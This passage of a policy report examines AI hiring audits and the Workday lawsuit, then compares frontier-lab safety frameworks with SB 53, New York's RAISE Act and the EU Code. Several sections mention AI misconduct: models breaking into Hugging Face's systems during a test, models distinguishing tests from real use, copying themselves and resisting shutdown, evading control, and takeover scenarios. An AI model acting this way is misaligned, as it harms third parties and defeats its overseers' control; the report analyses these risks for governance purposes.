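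A good overall ratio can hide a bad one for a particular job. In this invented example, one vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 1.00 |
| Analyst job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 0.86 |

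The combined figure is above 0.8, but a Black applicant for the analyst job has a much lower chance than a white applicant. City guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor data from several employers, and the official example appears to merge all of it.

Bommasani and colleagues found this problem in the pymetrics data. When they analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 and statistically significant. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. These figures come from the minority of applicants who reported their race. A low ratio does not by itself make a tool illegal, because an employer may be able to show that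 the test is necessary for the job.

### How many employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job applicant could find the documents the law requires. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study could not determine how many of the others had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might be ignoring the law, might not use such software, or might have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the software enough for the law to apply. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results found a reason not to publish.

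The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one problem among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed. The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

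Even a better-run department would find it difficult to rely on complaints, because applicants often don't know that an employer has used AI to screen them, according to a statement on the audit reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The Wells Fargo borrowers were in much the same position.

### Colorado's broader test and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a test that would have been harder for employers to avoid. It defined a high-risk system as one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making it. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether someone gets a job, education, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or an essential government service, or on the cost or terms of any of these.

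An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the result. The software score with a third of the weight would easily have met that test. A recruiter's final approval would not have changed this, as long as the score could have affected the decision.

Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* explains that the Act gave both providers and deployers a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a risk management programme. The definition also covered many harmless uses of AI, and businesses complained about the cost of complying.

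None of these duties ever applied, because Colorado replaced the 2024 Act before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026). In a special session in August 2025, the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit then challenged the Act, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while the state prepared its replacement, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

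Colorado's new law drops the "high-risk" label and covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Until then, applicants can rely only on general laws, such as the ban on employment discrimination.

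DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that employers and vendors will no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining duties as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. These could help an applicant find out about a bad score and contest it. But she would have to do so separately with each employer, and under both Colorado laws, a system is judged by its part in a single decision.

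### Ten employers with one model

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model with the same inputs and cut-off, one wrong result means ten rejections, so the chance is one in ten.

Now suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to all ten employers:

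| | Independent errors | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | About 651 | 100 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten | Almost certainly none | 100 |

Every employer has the same 10% error rate in both columns, so an audit of any one of them would give the same result. The impact ratio could be a perfect 1.0 in both if the errors fell evenly across racial groups. A rule that examines one employer at a time therefore can't detect the difference.

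Ten wrongful rejections do more than ten times the harm of one, because someone turned down by one employer can still be hired by the other nine. Being turned down by all ten leaves a person without a job, and long unemployment can use up savings, damage health and make the next employer less likely to hire them. The total harm therefore depends on how often the rejections fall on the same people, which is unusual for aggregate harm. Someone who only counted wrongful rejections would miss this and have no reason to prefer the first column, and the same model even spares 551 people from any wrongful rejection.

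Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* that employers can also lose from algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. In their model, competing firms hire from one pool of candidates, and each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than that judgement. Choosing the algorithm can be in each firm's interest, yet the firms together may end up with worse hires than if they had all judged for themselves. If the algorithm underrates an excellent candidate, every firm passes her over, whereas one of them might have noticed her if they had judged separately.

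Systems can produce similar results without being identical. *Picking on the Same Person?*, by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), found that models trained on the same data reliably gave more similar outcomes. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, which is a problem for audits that compare only groups. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning*, by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), examined commercial systems for text, images and speech. In all 11 datasets, there were some inputs that every available system got wrong. When one system improved, it mostly did so on inputs that a competitor already got right, and it rarely helped the people whom every system failed.

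### Repeated rejections at 156 employers

The pymetrics study is the first to follow real applicants across many employers that use one vendor's software. It covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5 and were labelled "not recommended". The employer made the decision, but a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so recruiters were unlikely to consider many people the software had not recommended.

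The models mostly differed from client to client, but pymetrics kept each applicant's results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Someone who played badly in January would have had the same result used for an application in November. The researchers also found 42 models that served more than one company.

The software rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but the researchers' more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rate, was also well below the observed figures.

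Any sensible test would produce some of this gap. A person without the skills for a type of work should expect rejection from most employers who offer it, but the baseline treats each application as if it came from a different, randomly chosen person. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they could not say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have been good at the job. The one-in-ten figure in the hypothetical case applies to qualified people, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for real applicants.

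The researchers also compared their results with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the independent baseline. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess in the pymetrics data may come from employers sharing a single vendor. But the experimenters designed the fictional applicants to be about equally attractive to employers, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ much more, and that alone would make their rejections cluster.

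Most people in the data applied to only one position that used pymetrics, so repeated rejection by this vendor affected relatively few of them. The problem would be larger if a vendor had more of the market or if different vendors made the same mistakes.

### Language models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, suggests that changing vendors may not be enough. The researchers compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

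Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models also made similar errors when they came from different companies. The study then simulated hiring with these models and found effects in line with the theory of monoculture.

The models in the study are older than those an employer could buy at the end of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they would wrongly reject fewer people. But the remaining mistakes could still fall on the same people, and the trend in the study suggests they would.

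### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main court case on whether a software vendor can be held legally responsible for rejections at many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment platform and has been rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening software discriminates by race, age and disability.

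The court first had to decide whether employment law covers a software company. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to try again. In July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she ruled that Workday was not an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. She cited the number of rejections and their timing, including one that arrived outside business hours and less than an hour after Mobley applied.

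The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued on 16 May, let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday. Workday objected that employers choose which features to turn on, and that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period at issue. The judge treated Workday's AI recommendation system as one "unified policy" whose overall effect the plaintiffs could try to prove with common evidence. She also held that applicants can seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they would have got the job, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms.

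This comes closer than Local Law 144 or either Colorado law to judging the software by its effect across employers. A ruling of 22 June 2026 went further in the same direction. It allowed the plaintiffs' claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). That law makes a vendor directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that each customer broke the law. In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

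More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs are also asking to represent nationwide classes of applicants. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) covered that request in September. Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

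The plaintiffs still have to prove almost all of their case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. If the two groups also had the same rejection rates, that would count strongly against the plaintiffs, but reports of similar outcomes don't show whether they did.

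A long run of rejections proves little without such data. If an applicant had a 3% chance of an interview at each employer, the chance of being rejected by all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Out of 10,000 people who each applied for 100 jobs, nearly 500 would get no interviews by chance. Workday has tested its software for bias, but the judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the results. An audit under Local Law 144 would not settle the age claim either, because it doesn't have to cover age.

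Even a complete victory would solve only part of the problem. If ten employers reject the same man because he plays a screening game too cautiously, and cautious play is equally common in every protected group, he probably has no discrimination claim against anyone.

### Whether employers differ enough

Workday's defence is also a serious objection to the ten-employer calculation. The company says that two different firms built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. Employers with different cut-offs and training data will disagree about some applicants, and even a little disagreement makes it much less likely that all ten wrongly reject the same qualified person. If five of the employers shared a model and the other five made independent errors, that chance would fall from one in ten to one in a million.

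The pymetrics data partly supports this objection. The researchers simulated how 939 applicants would have fared with 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But few people can apply for hundreds of jobs in different cities and industries. When the simulation included only positions that had drawn some of the same applicants as the jobs a person had actually applied for, that person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

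Human recruiters can share prejudices too. In the experiment with fictional applications, employers discriminated against people with distinctively Black names in about 7% of jobs. If ten recruiters all distrust a gap in someone's work history, that person faces ten rejections without any software. Replacing a shared model with human judgement would therefore help only if the recruiters disagreed with each other more than the models do. Their disagreement would also have a drawback, because some of it would come from carelessness.

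The best argument for a common tool is that a vendor can correct a fault once for everybody. Changing the outcome predicted by the patient risk score removed most of its measured racial gap in a test, without anyone having to persuade thousands of doctors individually. But a vendor can also spread a new fault to every customer with one update, and it can't fix a fault it doesn't know about. The evidence that some people are rejected everywhere is in the combined records of many employers, which no single employer can see.

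Vendors can often see when several employers reject the same applicant. pymetrics gave each applicant a unique identifier, which allowed the researchers to count repeated rejections. A city or state could require large vendors to report the share of applicants their software rejects for every position they apply for, alongside the impact ratio for each job. A high share would not prove that the rejections were wrong, but an auditor could use it to decide whose cases to examine. Measuring this share currently depends on vendors volunteering their data, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing so.

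## Catastrophic and systemic risk in lab frameworks and frontier laws

A general-purpose AI model can draft a cover letter, fix a program or explain how a virus spreads, so it has no single intended use. The EU's high-risk list usually covers it only once someone builds it into a tool for a listed purpose. It may also not have harmed anyone when its developer rates its risk. Rules for the most capable models, often called frontier models, therefore use society-centred definitions, which count large-scale death, destruction or disruption.

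AI companies wrote such definitions before lawmakers did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This helps explain why the laws focus on much the same dangers as the frameworks: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

### Six definitions compared

Three leading companies have voluntary frameworks that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, covers severe risks from "high-impact capabilities".

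OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it appears not to have released a new version by early December. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

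| Framework or law | Whose harm | Severity threshold | Unit of counting | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The public and the economy | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified, but the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee |
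| Anthropic | Humanity and global systems | No general number; existential threats or "fundamental destabilization" | Not specified | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google | Society at large | "Severe" risks, linked to levels of capability | What one model can do | Google's internal governance bodies |
| SB 53 | People and owners of property | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident | The developer assesses the risk; the state attorney general enforces the law |
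| RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California | The developer assesses the risk; state officials supervise and enforce |
| EU AI Act and Code | The public, people's fundamental rights and society as a whole | A "significant impact" on the EU market; no number | Effects that can spread at scale | The provider assesses the risk; the European Commission supervises |

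OpenAI's thresholds are at least 40 times California's for casualties and at least 200 times California's for economic damage. A disaster that killed 300 people would count as catastrophic under California's law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

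OpenAI uses the lower figures in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May to explain how it meets the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. For harm to people, it mentions only deaths, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries.

This lower threshold may make little practical difference. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the top tier in the legal document describes almost the same abilities as the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework. A model that reaches one will normally reach the other, whether the company is concerned about 50 deaths or 5,000. The list of dangerous abilities therefore probably excludes more harms than the minimum number of deaths does.

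Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses the thresholds in SB 53 and similar laws in separate documents. It is more specific about new chemical and biological weapons, where its concern is events at least as bad as COVID-19. Without a general numerical threshold, nobody can avoid the definition by keeping a harm just below the number, but the executives who apply the definition have more discretion.

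### What the California law leaves out

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The law defines these risks through several conditions, and a harm must meet all of them:

- **The model.** It must be a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
- **The conduct.** The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.
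- **The loss.** The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- **The incident.** That loss must come from a single incident.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material. The law excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government and from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

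Australia's unlawful Robodebt claims came to about US$1.3 billion at 2021 exchange rates, above the monetary threshold. They would still fail almost every other condition, because the software did simple division and the government issued the debts one person at a time. A frontier model doing the same work would also fall outside the definition if officials supervised it and sent the demands.

Each condition has a reasonable purpose. Developers can't test a model for every possible harm, and the limits on conduct focus them on dangers their own models might create. The single-incident condition is harder to justify because it excludes some harms that meet all the other conditions.

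### An attack that recurs every month

Suppose a frontier model, acting without supervision, disables a hospital group's computers once a month. Each attack kills or seriously injures 45 people and causes $90 million in damage. Over a year, the attacks harm 540 people and cost $1.08 billion. Both totals exceed California's thresholds, but no single attack reaches either threshold, as one that killed or seriously injured 51 people would.

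| Definition | One attack | Twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Below the threshold | Below, unless the attacks count as one incident |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Below the threshold | Arguably above |
| OpenAI | Below the threshold | Below; the total would take almost four years to reach 2,000 people |
| Anthropic | Below the threshold | Probably below |
| EU AI Act | Unclear | Could qualify if the attacks had a significant impact across the market |

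New York's original bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. When New York adopted California's definition, it halved the number of victims needed but made it harder to count repeated harms together. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Lawmakers therefore already had wording that would have covered the hospital attacks.

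A regulator could try to treat a year of attacks by one model as a single incident, since SB 53 does not define the word. The law also covers the risk of crossing the threshold, and real attacks would not harm exactly 45 people every time. If the number varied randomly around 45, in the way that monthly road deaths vary around an average, it would exceed 50 in about one month in five. The chance of at least one such month in a year would be

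1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93

or 93%. A developer that could foresee the attacks should therefore treat them as a catastrophic risk, even though the average attack is below the threshold.

That reasoning does not help with harm spread thinly over many people. Suppose a model cheats 10,000 people a month out of $10,000 each, through separate conversations. Together the victims lose $1.2 billion a year, but there is almost no chance that any single incident will reach $1 billion. The single-incident wording is a bigger obstacle for these victims than for the hospital's patients.

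SB 53 has a separate reporting rule that partly fills the gap. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and this kills or injures even one person, the developer must tell the state, normally within 15 days. Officials could then notice a pattern. But the rule depends on how the harm happened, so it would not cover fraud committed with a model that was working as designed.

### The five tests for a tracked harm

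OpenAI excludes harms differently, by closely tracking an area of capability only if the danger meets five criteria. Frontier AI must have a plausible way to cause severe harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must reach the severity threshold, be "net new", and be either instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI counts a harm as net new if the same kind of person could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021, without access to frontier AI. Experts could already make some biological weapons in 2021, but if a model allowed novices to make them, the harm would still be net new. Fixing the baseline at 2021 also prevents it from rising every year. If OpenAI compared each new model with the previous one, every step could look small even if ten steps together made a weapon much easier to build.

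The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately, or that the harm be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Of the five criteria, it is the most likely to exclude slow damage. The table applies all five to two dangers. Its answers are an interpretation of the criteria, not OpenAI's own ratings.

| Criterion | Helping novices make a known biological weapon | AI that gradually shifts political opinions |
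|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable before release | Largely | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Disputed |
| Net new | Yes, because novices could not do it before | Possibly, because of the scale and low cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually no |

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but thought OpenAI should have kept watching for it.

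OpenAI has a second list for dangers that fail the criteria but need more research, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Persuasion is not on that list either. This weakens the argument that OpenAI left it out simply because it was too hard to measure, since the second list is partly meant for abilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously.

Companies can reach different conclusions about the same danger. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. OpenAI covered manipulation again in its May 2026 legal document because the document had to follow the EU Code, which did not supply a way to measure this danger. OpenAI called its approach "exploratory" and set no detailed tiers for manipulation, though it had done so for weapons and cyberattacks.

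### Systemic is not the same as catastrophic

Catastrophic risk is about how bad an event could be, and systemic risk is about how far harm spreads. A laboratory accident that killed 1,000 people in one town would be catastrophic, but the harm might not spread any further. If employers everywhere stopped hiring junior staff, the harm would be systemic even though nobody died and no single decision caused it.

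Official documents use "catastrophic" and "systemic" inconsistently. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists only labour market effects and risks to human autonomy under "systemic risks". It classifies cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use. OpenAI, by contrast, uses "systemic" for both the risks California calls catastrophic and those the EU calls systemic, so its list of systemic risks includes cyberattacks and weapons but not job losses.

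The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than OpenAI's list. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and be able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

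The Code of Practice effectively narrows this. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. But each company decides whether any of these is systemic for its own model.

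### The dispute over discrimination and rights

Independent experts drafted the Code with contributions from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Their first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could consider.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested in a letter to the Commission. They argued that the Act requires providers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a voluntary code should not reinterpret a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed on. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information.

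The Act gives the narrower list some support, because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and software doesn't need to be advanced to discriminate. The Dutch childcare model was much weaker than any frontier model, and the American patient score was biased because of what it predicted, not because it was powerful. Discrimination law and the rules for high-risk uses also apply to biased software, whereas few other rules require a developer to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

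But the Act also refers to a model's reach. A bias that harmed 50 job applicants in a little-used model could harm 50,000 in a popular one. As with the pymetrics software, the developer would be better placed than any single employer to see the total number harmed.

The final Code was a compromise. It restored rights to the risks that companies must consider but left them off the short list of four specified risks. After OpenAI's own risk identification process, for example, its legal document "currently addresses" exactly those four and has no category for discrimination or privacy. OpenAI may have had good reasons for leaving them out, but the list doesn't include those reasons, so someone affected by a biased answer can't find them there.

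Bengio and colleagues made a similar choice when they limited their 2026 report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, and intend other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel, to cover them. This division of labour is sensible for a scientific report, but it works less well for company safety rules if nobody else has the access needed to study what the company left out.

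### Dangers without a victim or a listed use

Person-centred rules can't easily deal with a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. Suppose a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, but in most years nobody dies. A regulator that waited for complaints would see nothing wrong until the disaster happened.

Cyberattacks are currently the best example of a danger that institutions can detect early with society-centred rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based the rating on what the model could do, so it did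 not need to identify a victim or predict what customers would use the model for.

The framework also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and to limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI had earlier paused some training for two weeks because other OpenAI models, during a security test, had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident did have a victim, but the harm was far below any of the severity thresholds.

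OpenAI based the rating on automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. In the expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company also reported that Astra was significantly better than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding flaws and developing exploits for them.

These are the company's own results. The benchmark figures are for Astra with the wider access OpenAI reserved for defensive security work, so ordinary users could not expect the same performance. But developers need to measure a model's ability without the usual restrictions, because criminals may find a way around them or steal the model.

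An institution-centred assessor might have noticed little beyond OpenAI's legal exposure. A person-centred list of uses would not have covered a general-purpose model that can help both security staff and attackers. A definition based on capability works better than either approach for this kind of danger.

OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves the company to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the company writes that standard and judges whether the safeguards meet it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, two days after the company confirmed the rating.

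Anthropic gives outsiders a somewhat larger role. If a model can largely automate AI research and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information, the company must have at least one external reviewer examine the report. The reviewer can publish criticism but can't stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to release a model. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve.

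Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This may be right, but the argument can weaken a developer's duty even when the danger is the same. Every developer can make it, and if they all do, the total risk can rise even though each considers its own contribution small.

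### Severe harm that builds up slowly

Some researchers argue that society-centred definitions focus on the wrong kind of catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive catastrophe comes from a sudden event, such as a very powerful AI system taking control. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society over time until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

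The smaller harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, which include manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, make each other worse. If people no longer trust the news, a government finds it harder to warn them about a cyberattack. If many of them have also lost their jobs, the same attack may cause unrest. An assessor who rated each harm separately could call all of them tolerable and miss the danger of the combination.

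Under SB 53, the final cyberattack might count as catastrophic, but the years of damage that made it so destructive would not. The developer of the model used in the attack could also argue that its model was only a small part of the cause.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that may happen without a final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in more and more of these roles, the institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

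Each step could be reasonable for whoever takes it. A company that refused to replace its staff might lose to a cheaper competitor, and a government that protected human jobs might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one area would weaken people's protection in the others. Workers who had lost economic importance would find it harder to win political protection, and companies with more money could influence laws and culture.

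Suppose wages fall from 60% of a country's national income to 20% over 20 years, an average of two percentage points a year. Nobody dies in an identifiable incident, no model commits a crime, and governments can in theory reverse the change at any time. The change would therefore not meet SB 53's definition, and probably not OpenAI's last criterion. By the time most people agreed that it was severe, they might no longer have enough political influence to reverse it.

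Neither argument shows that such a future is likely. Societies have adapted to other technologies that replaced workers, and voters can tax companies or change the law while they still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues must assume that AI will eventually do most human work more cheaply, and that governments will respond too late. Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on several harms reinforcing one another faster than institutions can repair the damage. These assumptions are plausible enough to study, but much harder to test than a claim that a model can break into a computer.

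### Measurability and focus

Defenders of the narrower definitions have two good replies. A developer can test a model's ability to exploit software before release, but no laboratory test can show how the model will affect wages over 20 years. Many companies and governments would also share responsibility for that outcome, so a rule requiring one developer to prevent it might achieve little.

The other reply is that a safety team that must assess every social effect of a general-purpose model may have less time for the few that could kill thousands of people. A long list also makes it easier for a company to write many pages of weak analysis instead of making the hard decision about whether to release a model.

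In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) want developers to address harms that could be widespread and difficult to reverse by testing models before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutting a system down. For effects that build up over time, such as those on work and education, they recommend sustained monitoring and early adjustment. This answers much of the objection about measurement, because nobody would have to predict future wages from a test on one model.

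Measurability does not clearly separate catastrophic risks from slow harms. Catastrophic abilities are easier to test in advance, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Slow harms are often easier to observe once they have begun, and governments already measure employment, fraud losses and wages.

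Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts an organisation emphasises and whom it consults. If a company excludes an effect at that stage because it lacks a test for it, its staff have little reason to develop one.

A company's framework can cover smaller risks as well as severe ones. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated the announcement of its framework to introduce Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, which are meant to help it spot "less extreme risks sooner". The company kept its existing thresholds for severe risks. The new levels still measure what a model can do, so they may not reveal slow changes in society.

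Lawmakers could similarly keep the single-incident rule for the strictest duties before release and also require developers to report related harms that together pass the same threshold within 12 months. The hospital attacks and the fraud against 10,000 people a month would then count. Developers would reasonably object that they can't see everything customers do with their models, so the law could require them to report only what they knew or could find out with reasonable effort. Someone else would have to combine reports from several companies, hospitals and banks.

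Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

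## Chatbots and users in mental health crises

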